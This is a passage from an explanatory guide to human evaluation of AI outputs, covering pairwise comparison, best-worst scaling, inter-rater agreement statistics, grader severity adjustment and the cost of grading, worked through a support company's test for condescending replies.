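$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}.$$

It follows that the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one item beats the other.

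Suppose the support company shows its graders 100 pairs of replies, each an old and a new reply to the same customer, and they choose the new one as more condescending in 70. The difference between the versions is

$$\beta_{\text{new}} - \beta_{\text{old}} = \ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85,$$

with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{70}+\frac{1}{30}} \approx 0.22.$$

"Winning" here means being more condescending, so a higher score is worse. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, which means the new version would be the more condescending one in 60% to 78% of pairs. The interval excludes 0, the value for no difference, so the company can be fairly confident that the new version is more condescending. The calculation treats the 100 judgements as independent. If ten graders all judged the same ten pairs, the uncertainty would be larger, because ten judgements of one pair give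 little information about the assistant's other replies.

With only two versions, the model adds little to the count of 70 out of 100. It is more useful when there are several versions and some are never compared directly. Suppose the company also compares the old version with its human employees, and graders find the old version more condescending in 60 of 100 pairs. The odds are 7 to 3 in the first comparison and 3 to 2 in the second. Multiplying them gives 7 to 2, so the model predicts that graders would find the new version more condescending than the employees in about 78% of pairs. A few direct comparisons would test this prediction. It could be wrong if, for example, graders object to the assistant's long explanations in one comparison and to the employees' abruptness in the other.

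The model also accounts for which replies each reply was compared with. If one reply is judged more condescending than three polite replies, and another more condescending than three rude ones, both have three wins, but the second reply's wins are stronger evidence of condescension.

### Marking essays without a detailed rubric

In comparative judgement, as used in education, teachers or examiners make many choices between two pieces of work, and a model uses those choices to score every piece. This method lets them mark writing without a detailed rubric. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) asked examiners for "holistic and intuitive" judgements. The examiners were to keep in mind the general skills that the exam assesses, but they could rely on a gut reaction and didn't have to explain it.

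Researchers have used comparative judgement for several qualities that are hard to specify. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) mentions students' conceptual understanding and the quality of teachers' explanations. In Brazil, 142 legislators compared pairs of ministries, choosing the one their party would rather control.

Kinnear and colleagues collected the original choices from 101 sessions of comparative judgement, about three quarters of them in education, and calculated the reliability of the scores in two ways. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability,

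$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2},$$

where $SD^2$ is the variance of the scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. It estimates how much of the spread in the scores is real. The median was .91, which is very high for judgements of this kind.

The second method is easier to interpret. It splits the judges at random into two groups, calculates scores separately from each group's choices, and correlates the two sets of scores. With 100 splits per session, the median correlation across sessions was .79. This figure is conservative because each group has only half the data. The standard correction for halving, $2r/(1+r)$, would raise it to about .88, though the correction's assumptions don't strictly hold here.

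People can still disagree when they compare items, however. Three sessions had low reliability despite more than 100 comparisons per item. In all three, the judges were ordinary consumers whose tastes in cold-brew coffee, ice cream or pizza differed. If customers' ideas of condescension differ as much as those tastes, pairwise comparison won't produce one reliable scale of it.

Christodoulou and Wheadon report in *The black box of AI assessment* that two people comparing schoolchildren's creative writing choose the same essay about 85% of the time. They run No More Marking, which sells comparative judgement to schools, so they have an interest in the method, but they also see a great many comparisons. The percentage depends on the pairs as well as the people. Almost everyone would choose a brilliant essay over a barely started one, but two support replies to the same customer may be nearly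 alike and so harder to choose between.

### Are the reliability figures inflated?

Some of the highest reliability figures come from adaptive pairing, in which software uses earlier choices to pair items of similar quality. This should save work, because examiners learn little from comparing a very good essay with a very bad one. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. A likely reason is that when an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck, the software then pairs it mostly with other early winners. It is seldom compared with early losers that are just as good, so the chance gap between their scores remains. That gap increases $SD^2$, and with it the reliability.

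The effect also appears with real essays. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 essays with a reported reliability of 0.97 under adaptive pairing and 0.72 under random pairing. Yet the scores from random pairing predicted the students' other English results slightly better. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such worries led No More Marking to stop developing its own adaptive system. On its guidance page, *Reliability*, the company calls scale separation reliability "contentious and arguably opaque" and advises researchers to also report the correlation between two independent groups of judges.

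The criticism applies mainly to adaptive pairing, which a small company has little reason to use. For random pairing, Kinnear and colleagues found that the usual statistic is a reasonable guide to agreement between groups of judges, but recommend aiming for at least .8 rather than the customary .7. They suggest about ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

### Does comparing help, or just having more judges?

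Supporters of comparative judgement argue that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones. Benton and Gallacher tested whether the method instead works because it statistically combines many judgements of each essay. Seventeen examiners had already marked all 150 essays one at a time. For every pair in the study with random pairing, Benton and Gallacher replaced the judge's choice with whichever essay one of these examiners had given the higher mark. These artificial comparisons predicted the students' other results about as well as the real ones. Adjusting single marks for each examiner's harshness and spread of marks removed almost half of the real comparisons' advantage over ordinary marking.

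Walland and Benton found something similar when fifteen experienced examiners scored or compared essays by 16-year-olds in England. With the simple rubric, examiners gave each essay 0 to 6 for content and organisation and 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. When three examiners scored each essay this way, the average correlated .71 with the student's mark on another essay. Pairwise comparison reached the same correlation when each essay was in ten comparisons, but took almost twice as much of the examiners' time. Each method used different essays, and the small differences in correlation were not statistically significant, so the experiment can't show that either method measures writing better.

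Comparing may also be more like scoring than it looks. *Editorial* (2022), in the assessment journal *Research Matters*, mentions judges who were told not to mark the work in the traditional way but found that they could compare two pieces only by marking each one.

These results weaken the claim that comparison captures qualities a rubric misses. A company with a workable rubric and several graders who understand it should expect scoring to work about as well as comparison. But the examiners had years of shared practice in judging school essays. Comparison is most likely to help when graders lack such practice, as a panel of customers would if asked to score condescension, but none of these experiments tested a panel like that.

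### Best-worst scaling and a test of six methods

Best-worst scaling is a compromise between comparing pairs and ranking a long list. A grader sees a small group of outputs, usually four, and picks the one with the most of a quality and the one with the least. If she picks A as the most condescending and D as the least, those choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. In the simplest scoring, an output gains a point each time a grader picks it as the most and loses one each time a grader picks it as the least.

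In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) compared this method with several others at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They gave four models a passage about listening tests (tests of audio quality) and asked why people conduct them. From 20 answers by each model, they selected a good one and a bad one. Twenty people judged the resulting eight texts for honesty and comprehensibility, five people with each of four methods. Everyone could also write comments and gave an interview afterwards, and these counted as the fifth and sixth methods.

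| Method | Order of the models, best first | Average time per person | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 26 minutes | €69 |
| Yes or no on each criterion | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 33 minutes | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama, Luminous | 38 minutes | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama, Mistral | 61 minutes | €2,297 |

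In the study's overall scores, GPT-4 always came first, but pairwise comparison and best-worst scaling put the other three models in exactly opposite orders. GPT-4 won because even its bad answer was decent, whereas one of Luminous's texts was only a column of letters. The methods gave much more similar results for the eight individual texts, probably because telling a sensible answer from gibberish is easy with any method.

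The cost advantage of ratings is uncertain. Popp and colleagues estimated the costs, at €12 per hour, of a study large enough to detect differences between the eight texts. The gap arises mainly because they calculated that such a study would need 13 people for ratings and 187 for pairwise comparison, and they based these numbers on five people per method. The workload was also uneven, because people who compared pairs answered ten questions about each of the 28 possible pairs, while those who used best-worst scaling judged only the two overall qualities. Popp and colleagues did not test the reliability of any method and say that five people are too few for meaningful comparisons between the models.

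The participants' feedback is more useful. Three of the five who compared pairs found it tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim because the same texts kept reappearing. People who used best-worst scaling complained less about repetition but found it hard to choose the best and worst texts. Nearly half of all participants had trouble judging whether a text was "honest", whichever method they used, partly because they couldn't know what the model intended. The interviews revealed more than the written comments, and Popp and colleagues recommend combining ratings with a supervised conversation.

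Asking people to rank larger groups can make the scores look better than they are. Walland and Benton also had examiners rank packs of ten essays. The reliability statistic was .92, compared with .87 for pairwise comparison, but the ranks correlated less with results on the students' other essay (.64, compared with .74 for pairwise comparison). Part of the difference in correlation comes from the sample, since the original marks for the ranked essays were also slightly worse predictors.

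### What a comparison leaves out

If graders find the new version more condescending in 70 of 100 pairs, the company knows which version is worse, but not whether either is acceptable. One remedy is to mix the rubric's anchor examples into the comparisons. If most of the new version's replies seem more condescending than an anchor that scored 2, the company has a problem regardless of how condescending the old version was.

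The result also measures how often people notice a difference, not how much it matters. Suppose the new version adds one faintly patronising word to every reply. Careful graders might choose it as more condescending in 95 of 100 pairs, although hardly any customer would complain. Suppose instead that it insults 5 customers in 100 and otherwise writes exactly like the old version. Graders would pick it in those 5 pairs and guess in the other 95, so they would be expected to pick it about 52 or 53 times in total. This more serious fault would barely affect the comparison, but a rubric would record it as five replies with a score of 1.

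Comparisons also give the company less to act on. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) lists the lack of diagnostic detail as a main disadvantage, along with uncertainty about how the judges decided. The company can ask graders for a one-line reason, but this takes time and loses some of the benefit of a quick, intuitive choice.

Another difficulty is the number of possible pairs, which is $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ outputs. Sixty replies make 1,770 pairs, and 120 make 7,140. Graders don't have to judge every pair. Walland and Benton's 150 essays could form 11,175 pairs, but 750 comparisons were enough for each essay to appear ten times. The large numbers matter to the support company only if it wants a score for every reply. If it only wants to compare the two versions, it can pair the old and new replies to each customer, which takes even fewer comparisons.

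### Length and formatting

When people choose between two answers, they may respond to features that have little to do with the question, such as length or neat formatting. Public voting sites have this problem on a large scale. Dunlap and colleagues, for example, found that voters on Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, liked formatting. In 2024 the site's operators added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model behind their ranking and found that length had by far the largest effect. Both findings concern old models, and the size of the effect may have changed. Longer answers also don't always win. In the Fraunhofer study, GPT-4's wordy answers lost to the best answers from other models, which were more concise.

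The company can check its results by splitting the pairs by length. Suppose the new reply was much longer in 60 of the 100 pairs, and graders chose it as more condescending in 48 of these (80%). In the other 40 pairs, the replies were about equally long, and graders chose the new one in 22 (55%), close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the overall difference would then be connected with length.

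But this doesn't prove that the graders were biased. Explaining what a password is makes a reply both condescending and longer, so removing the effect of length would also remove part of what the company wants to measure. Someone has to read the longer replies to find out what the extra text contains. Length probably misled the graders if the extra text lists other useful settings, but they were right if it tells the customer things she plainly knows. Formatting is easier to handle, because the company can remove bold type and headings from both replies before showing them to graders.

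### Choosing between them

A rubric score is the better choice when the company needs to know whether replies are good enough to send, or how many are seriously bad. It also suits graders who already share a standard, and the developers can learn more from it about what to fix.

Comparing two replies is better for finding out which of two versions has more of a quality, especially if the differences are small and nearly every reply would get the same score. It also makes sense before anyone has written a rubric that works, because graders can start with little more than the name of the quality. The two replies should answer the same message, so that the grader has only one customer to keep in mind.

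The support company should use both methods to decide whether to release the new version. One group of graders scores single replies with the rubric, and another group compares pairs, so that seeing the old reply doesn't influence anyone's score for the new one. If the new version loses 70 of 100 comparisons but nearly all its replies score 3, it is only mildly worse than the old one, and the company may decide to accept that. If the comparisons are evenly split but several new replies score 1, the company should find out what went wrong in those replies before releasing the new version.

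## Measuring how far graders agree

A different panel might have judged the same replies differently, whether the support company collects scores or comparisons. The cheapest way to find out how much the choice of panel matters is to have several people judge the same replies and measure how far they agree.

### Which statistic fits which data

Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which two graders give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but two graders who guess will also agree quite often, and if both call nearly every reply fine, they will nearly always agree.

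Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the share of replies on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of each answer at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often than that. Its plain form suits two graders who sort outputs into categories. On a scale, the plain form treats scores of 1 and 3 as the same disagreement as scores of 2 and 3, so weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Fleiss's kappa extends the plain form to more than two graders.

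Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two scores of the same reply, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the full set, whichever replies they belong to. The researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. With squared distances, for example, a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 2 against a 3.

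The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{severity}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

Some versions of the ICC leave out the severity term, so they give a perfect 1 even if one grader scores every reply exactly one point lower than her colleague. The version above would give a lower value. An ICC can describe either a single grader or the average of a panel. The panel's figure is normally higher, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports.

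| Data | Statistic | Example at the support company |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, categories | Cohen's kappa | Two support workers mark whether each reply answers the question. |
| Two graders, ordered scores | Weighted kappa | The same two workers score completeness from 1 to 5. |
| Three or more graders, categories | Fleiss's kappa | Five customers each choose the more condescending reply in every pair. |
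| Any number of graders, with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha | Twelve customers each score some of the replies for respect. |
| A panel giving numerical scores | ICC | Three trained graders score every reply from 0 to 10. |

The Stanford textbook chapter *Reliability* treats alpha as the default for messy data from many graders because the other agreement coefficients it compares can't handle missing scores.

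### Two meanings of 88% agreement

Suppose two graders mark 100 ordinary replies as condescending or not, then mark another 100 that the company picked to include many condescending ones.

| | Ordinary replies | Picked replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both say condescending | 8 | 44 |
| Both say not condescending | 80 | 44 |
| Only the first grader says condescending | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second grader says condescending | 6 | 6 |
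| Agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 76% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Each grader calls 14 of the ordinary replies condescending and 86 not, so they would agree by chance on $0.14^2 + 0.86^2 \approx 0.76$ of them. Their actual agreement is 12 percentage points higher, which is half of the 24 points possible above chance. For the picked replies, chance agreement is only 50%, and their actual agreement is 38 points higher, out of a possible 50.

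*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page from the University at Buffalo, calls this the kappa paradox, but the lower kappa reflects a real difference in how often the graders agree that a reply is condescending. When one grader marks an ordinary reply as condescending, the other agrees 8 times in 14, or 57% of the time. Among the picked replies, the other agrees 44 times in 50, or 88%. The graders could even reach 88% overall agreement without agreeing on a single condescending reply, if both passed the same 88 replies and each flagged six that the other passed. Kappa would then be slightly below zero.

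The lower kappa doesn't show that the graders judged the ordinary replies less carefully. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, an article in a medical journal, distinguishes agreement, which is absolute, from reliability, which is relative. Bathroom scales that are off by half a kilo either way tell adults apart well enough but are nearly useless for newborn babies, whose weights are much closer together. The scales are equally precise in both cases. Kappa, alpha and the ICC all measure reliability, so they also depend on how much the graded items differ from one another.

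This is why fixed cut-offs mislead. A common convention calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so the company's two graders would move up a label simply because the mix of replies changed. Published conventions for labelling ICCs also differ, so *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls an ICC of 0.602 "good", while *Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) calls 0.606 "moderate".

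The company should publish the whole table of agreements and disagreements next to the kappa. Its test also needs enough condescending replies to show whether graders agree about them, and the Buffalo page recommends balancing the two answers for this purpose. The company should report that it balanced them, because readers should not expect a kappa of 0.76 on an ordinary day's replies.

### Agreement in recent studies

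In February 2026, Lv, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* how often experts agreed about long research reports written by AI systems. Three of their 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports and chose the one they preferred overall. Any two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three did so for 57.8% of pairs. Guessing would have given 50% and 25%. Fleiss's kappa was 0.43, because 71.4% is 21.4 points above chance out of a possible 50.

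Agreement was highest for reports on law and regulation (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). The researchers deliberately made the task hard by filtering out reports with obvious factual errors or muddled citations and keeping the two best for each question, so the experts rarely had a plainly bad report to agree on.

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) had three specialists in oral and facial surgery score 900 answers about mouth cancer on a scale from 1 to 5. The ICC for the panel's average was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.968 for comprehensiveness, but 0.737 for clarity. The six models' average scores ranged from 2.54 to 3.80 for accuracy, but only from 4.76 to 4.92 for clarity. The surgeons found nearly every answer very clear, so they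 had only small differences near the top of the scale to agree on.

Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, her reliability is $1.21/(1.21+0.09) \approx 0.93$. If the true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, her reliability falls to $0.09/(0.09+0.09) = 0.50$, even though she judges just as precisely.

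Zhao and colleagues had three experienced clinicians score the answers that ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 gave to questions from 120 women who had recently given birth.

| Criterion | ICC for one clinician | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.826 | 0.934 |
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 0.919 |
| Correctness | 0.741 | 0.895 |
| Safety | 0.740 | 0.895 |
| Readability | 0.339 | 0.606 |

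In another part of the study, clinicians scored the models' answers to 30 standard questions based on medical guidelines, and the panel's ICC was only 0.435 for correctness and 0.406 for safety. ChatGPT's final score for correctness was 4 on all 90 answers, and DeepSeek's average was 3.88. Almost all the answers were about equally correct, which lowers the ICC even though correctness was no vaguer a criterion than in the other part of the study.

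The high figures in the table should also be read with some caution, because Zhao and colleagues pooled the two models' answers. DeepSeek's final completeness score was 3 for all 120 women, while ChatGPT's averaged 4.68. The ICC could be very high because the clinicians agreed that ChatGPT's answers were more complete than DeepSeek's, even if they disagreed about which of ChatGPT's answers were the most complete.

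### Do people agree less about vaguer qualities?

Many people expect graders to agree less about qualities that are hard to put into words, and some of the evidence fits. The teachers in Karpinska's study agreed no better than chance about how likable a story was. In Ye's study, where physicians scored interpretations of blood tests, the two junior physicians' ratings of the clarity of GPT-5's output had the lowest ICC. The experts in Lv's study agreed less about the arts than about law.

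In that last comparison, the experts in every field answered the same broad question of which report they preferred overall. The results therefore show that agreement depends on the subject, but they don't compare a vague criterion with a precise one.

Other results suggest that graders don't always agree less about vaguer qualities. Helpfulness is surely vaguer than correctness or safety, yet Zhao's clinicians agreed about it slightly more. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed scores that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained graders, who rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. For overall quality, the rubric told graders to consider accuracy, coverage, coherence and anything else they felt was important. Weighted kappa was 0.47 for overall quality, close to coverage (0.48) and accuracy (0.50), and well above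 coherence (0.31), which had a much more specific definition. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to the many 7s graders gave, especially for coherence and accuracy. But skewed scores can't be the full explanation, since accuracy had them too and still had the highest kappa.

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, cites earlier work in which graders agreed more on one overall score than on separate, fine-grained scores, because an overall judgement is easier and more intuitive. Small disagreements about the parts may also cancel out in an overall score.

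Vagueness probably reduces agreement somewhat, but much less predictably than the usual advice assumes. None of these studies measured condescension. If the support company finds a low kappa for it, it should first count how many replies any grader called condescending, because kappa is unlikely to be high with only three or four in the sample.

### How graders go wrong

Some disagreement is random, but graders also make errors with a pattern. Four are common enough that a company should look for them routinely.

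| Error | What the grader does | How it shows in the data | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Scores lower than other graders throughout | A low average | She happened to get worse replies. |
| Halo effect | Lets one impression decide every criterion | Her scores for different criteria rise and fall together more than other graders' do | The qualities really do go together in the replies she read. |
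| Clustering in the middle | Avoids the top and bottom scores | A narrow spread of scores | The replies really are middling. |
| Drift | Changes her standard over time | Control replies get higher or lower scores later in the job | She recognises the control replies and has thought about them again. |

The last column is the reason to have graders score the same replies. If two graders score different replies, lower scores from one could mean a harsher grader or a worse batch. Having both score the same forty replies rules out the batch as an explanation.

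OpenAI's summary data contain several of these patterns. Three of the 15 graders were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe graders also kept to the middle of the scale. The halo effect is harder to establish. Scores on the four criteria were closely related, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 across the summarising systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish take this as support for their statistical model's assumption that the criteria measure one underlying quality, but a halo effect would produce the same result.

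Agreement statistics can't reveal drift that the whole panel shares. Some months after the first round, Vollmer and colleagues removed citations from the answers and had the surgeons score them again. The average for one system, a version of ChatGPT with access to the medical guideline, rose from 3.80 to 4.78. The ICC in the second round was 0.965, because the surgeons had all become more generous. They also correctly guessed which answers came from models with guideline access 98.5% of the time, so they may have been rewarding those answers for their source. Vollmer and colleagues therefore decided not to rely on the human scores to show the effect of guideline access.

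A careless grader is easier to spot. In *ProactBench* (2026), online workers compared two kinds of response by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six of the eight workers preferred the same kind in 80% to 100% of their comparisons. Another worker chose that kind 20% of the time and spent a median of 20 seconds on each pair, although reading both responses carefully took at least a minute. Excluding this worker raised the overall preference from about 80% to 89.5%. The researchers had set the one-minute cutoff before they collected any data, which matters because excluding a worker who disagrees could otherwise be an easy way to improve the result.

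### Adjusting for a severe grader

If one grader averages 2.6 on forty shared replies and another averages 2.1, the second is about half a point harsher. The simplest correction is to add half a point to her scores. This works acceptably in the middle of the scale but badly near the ends, where, for example, a reply with the maximum score of 3 can't go higher.

The many-facet Rasch model handles this better. Examiners have used it for decades, and it puts replies, criteria and graders on one scale. It describes the odds that a grader gives a particular score and not the one just below it:

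$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_{\text{reply}} - \delta_{\text{criterion}} - \lambda_{\text{grader}} - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the reply, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $\lambda$ is the grader's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for reaching score $k$. Suppose a reply has $\theta = 1$, the criterion has $\delta = 0$, and the thresholds for a 2 and a 3 are −0.5 and 0.5. The probabilities on the support company's three-point scale are then:

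| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grader, $\lambda = 0$ | 8% | 35% | 57% | 2.5 |
| Severe grader, $\lambda = 1$ | 27% | 45% | 27% | 2.0 |

Software finds the values of $\theta$, $\delta$, $\lambda$ and $\tau$ that best fit the scores. It can then use these values to calculate a reply's "fair average", the score the reply would be expected to get from graders of average severity.

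The calculation depends on overlap between the graders' assignments. If one group reads only replies from the old version and another reads only replies from the new one, no statistical model can separate harsher grading by the second group from worse replies by the new version. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five graders per output, with graders also overlapping across outputs.

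When the researchers adjusted OpenAI's summary scores in this way, the ranking changed. An older model, T5, had the highest raw average of any model, but after the adjustment two OpenAI models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe graders had scored one of these two models, so its raw average made it look worse than it was. A correction like this could change a company's decision, but the new ranking is doubtful. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each summarising system because a joint one could not be estimated, and it isn't clear what makes the separate scales comparable. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

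The model also makes assumptions that graders may break. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common versions assume a grader is equally severe with everyone she scores and that the order of scoring doesn't affect her severity, and it develops a version that relaxes these assumptions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that severity can drift and needs monitoring, so the company should keep its control replies whichever model it uses.

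Rasch models can also expose a bad scale, even when graders agree closely. Each higher score should be harder to reach than the one below it, so the thresholds $\tau_k$ should rise in order. If they don't, graders aren't using the scores as distinct steps. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions about hatefulness. The question about genocide originally had five possible answers, but the thresholds showed that people weren't using them properly, so the collection's creators reduced them to two. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the original questions, the models agreed well about whether a comment called for violence (an alpha of 0.758), but their thresholds were badly out of order.

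A company comparing two versions with a dozen graders can avoid most of this statistical adjustment by having every grader score the same mix of old and new replies. A harsh grader then lowers both averages about equally, so the difference between the versions barely changes. Adjustment matters more when graders have scored different items and can't be asked to start again.

### Averaging several graders

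Random errors partly cancel out when a company averages several people's scores. If a single grader has reliability $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ graders:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

For a quality on which one grader has a reliability of only 0.4, three graders give

$$\frac{3 \times 0.4}{1 + 2 \times 0.4} = \frac{1.2}{1.8} \approx 0.67,$$

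and six give $2.4/3 = 0.80$. Twelve would give 0.89, so each extra grader adds less than the one before. Even the readers in Diederich's study, whose grades had a median correlation of only .31, would have reached about .82 as a panel of ten.

The formula explains why weak agreement between individuals doesn't rule out grading a quality such as condescension. It also explains why some figures in research papers are so high. The ICC of 0.737 for clarity that Vollmer and colleagues reported is for the average of three surgeons' ratings, and working backwards with the formula gives about 0.48 for a single surgeon.

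However, it assumes that the graders' errors are independent, so averaging can't remove a mistake they all share. The Stanford chapter makes this point about model judges that favour whichever answer comes first, and it applies to people too. A better average for each reply is also not enough to prove a small difference between two model versions. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that for many common measures, even five to ten responses per item are too few for a reliable significance test.

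### Error or difference of opinion

The traditional view is that disagreement between graders is a nuisance to correct or average away. This makes sense when there is a right answer that some graders miss. If two support workers disagree about whether a reply gives the correct refund period, at least one of them is wrong, and the average of their answers has no useful meaning.

Other researchers object to applying this view everywhere. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues contrast it with a "perspectivist" approach, which treats differences between graders as information about how people read a text and includes them in the statistical model. For instance, a customer who finds "Great question!" patronising hasn't made a mistake.

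The two views need different calculations. Suppose twelve customers grade two replies. All twelve give the first a 2, while six give the second a 1 and six give it a 3. Both replies average 2, but only the second insulted any customers. For a quality like condescension, the company should report both the average score and the share of customers who gave each reply a 1.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, say that human graders bring both "divergent biases and subjective opinions". The scores alone don't distinguish the two. A Rasch model gives a high $\lambda$ both to a customer who is easily insulted and to a grader who has misread the rubric, and the software will adjust both their scores upwards. That would be bad if the easily insulted customers have limited English and the company recruited them because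 earlier models had talked down to people like them.

Showing people some replies twice, without telling them, helps to separate noise from stable differences between people. Suppose customers differ from one another on 32% of replies. If they also change their own scores on 30% of the repeated replies, nearly all the disagreement is noise. If they change their own scores on only 10%, most of it reflects stable differences between people.

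The company can then check whether those differences correspond to groups of customers. Suppose four of the twelve customers give a reply a 1, and those are exactly the four with limited English. If English had nothing to do with it, the chance of this would be 1 in $\binom{12}{4} = 495$. But anyone who searches several hundred replies for any pattern will find a few coincidences like this, so the company should choose which groups to compare before it looks at the scores.

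Reporting opinions takes more graders than estimating an average. If 30% of customers find a phrase insulting, a panel of three will include none of them 34% of the time, and a panel of ten 3% of the time. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* summarises related research, which concluded that the usual three to five people per item are too few and that a reliable benchmark needs at least ten.

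### A stricter rubric can lose the quality

A team with a low kappa may want to tighten the rubric until all graders give the same score, and for some criteria this is right. OpenAI's rubric for summaries capped the accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if the summary added anything that wasn't in the article. Ye and colleagues advised their physicians to give no more than 3 out of 5 to any answer with an invented fact or an unjustified inference. Such rules probably improve agreement, and they do little harm where graders are looking for definite faults.

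The same approach can produce scores that no longer measure condescension. While writing its rubric, the support team noticed the phrase "Don't worry" in 8 of the 20 replies it had agreed were patronising. If the team had made a rule that any reply with the phrase scores 1 and any other reply scores 3, graders would almost never have disagreed, and kappa would have been close to 1.

But the phrase also appeared in 12 of the 32 replies that the team had agreed were fine, so the rule would wrongly flag those and miss 12 of the 20 patronising ones. It would match the team's judgements on 54% of replies, where chance alone would give 53%, for a kappa of 0.03. Graders using the rule would agree perfectly with each other, but on something almost unrelated to condescension, and a program could search for the phrase without them.

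A less reliable score can be much more useful than this. If graders make only random errors, the correlation between their average score and the true quality is the square root of that average's reliability. The average score of six customers who respond to the tone itself, with a reliability of 0.80, could have a correlation of about 0.89 with the true quality.

Real revisions are subtler than a ban on one phrase, so a team may not notice when one goes too far. Whenever a revision raises agreement, the company can show fifty pairs of replies to some customers who have never seen the rubric and ask which reply in each pair is more condescending. If the new scores match those choices less often than the old scores did, the team should go back to the old rubric and hire more graders.

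## Working out the cost and the number of gradings

Every extra grader has to read every reply, so hiring more of them quickly becomes expensive. The cost of the scoring alone is

$$\text{cost} = n \times k \times \frac{m}{60} \times w$$

for $n$ replies, $k$ graders per reply, $m$ minutes per grading and an hourly wage of $w$.

Suppose three graders score 300 replies for the support company and take four minutes over each. That is 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, which costs $1,200 at $20 an hour and $9,000 at $150 an hour. The company also has to pay for the work around the scoring:

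| Item | Hours | Graders at $20 an hour | Graders at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring 300 replies three times | 60 | $1,200 | $9,000 |
| Hidden repeats, one for every ten replies | 6 | $120 | $900 |
| Training three graders for three hours each | 9 | $180 | $1,350 |
| Staff time for the rubric, pilot and checks, at $50 an hour | 45 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| Total | 120 | $3,750 | $13,500 |

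The training time covers 20 calibration replies, a ten-reply test and an hour of discussion. The staff hours are a guess, but they show why a budget that counts only scoring can be far too low. If graders cost $20 an hour, the company spends more on its own staff than on graders, and halving the number of replies would reduce the total cost by only 18%, compared with 37% if graders cost $150 an hour.

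Writing rubrics can cost far more than this if each case needs its own. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote separate rubrics for notes that an AI system drafted from medical appointments. The work took 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics, averaging 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric and $92,000 in total. The support company avoids most of this expense by using one rubric for all its replies, but that rubric can't list the facts each reply should contain.

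### What graders earn

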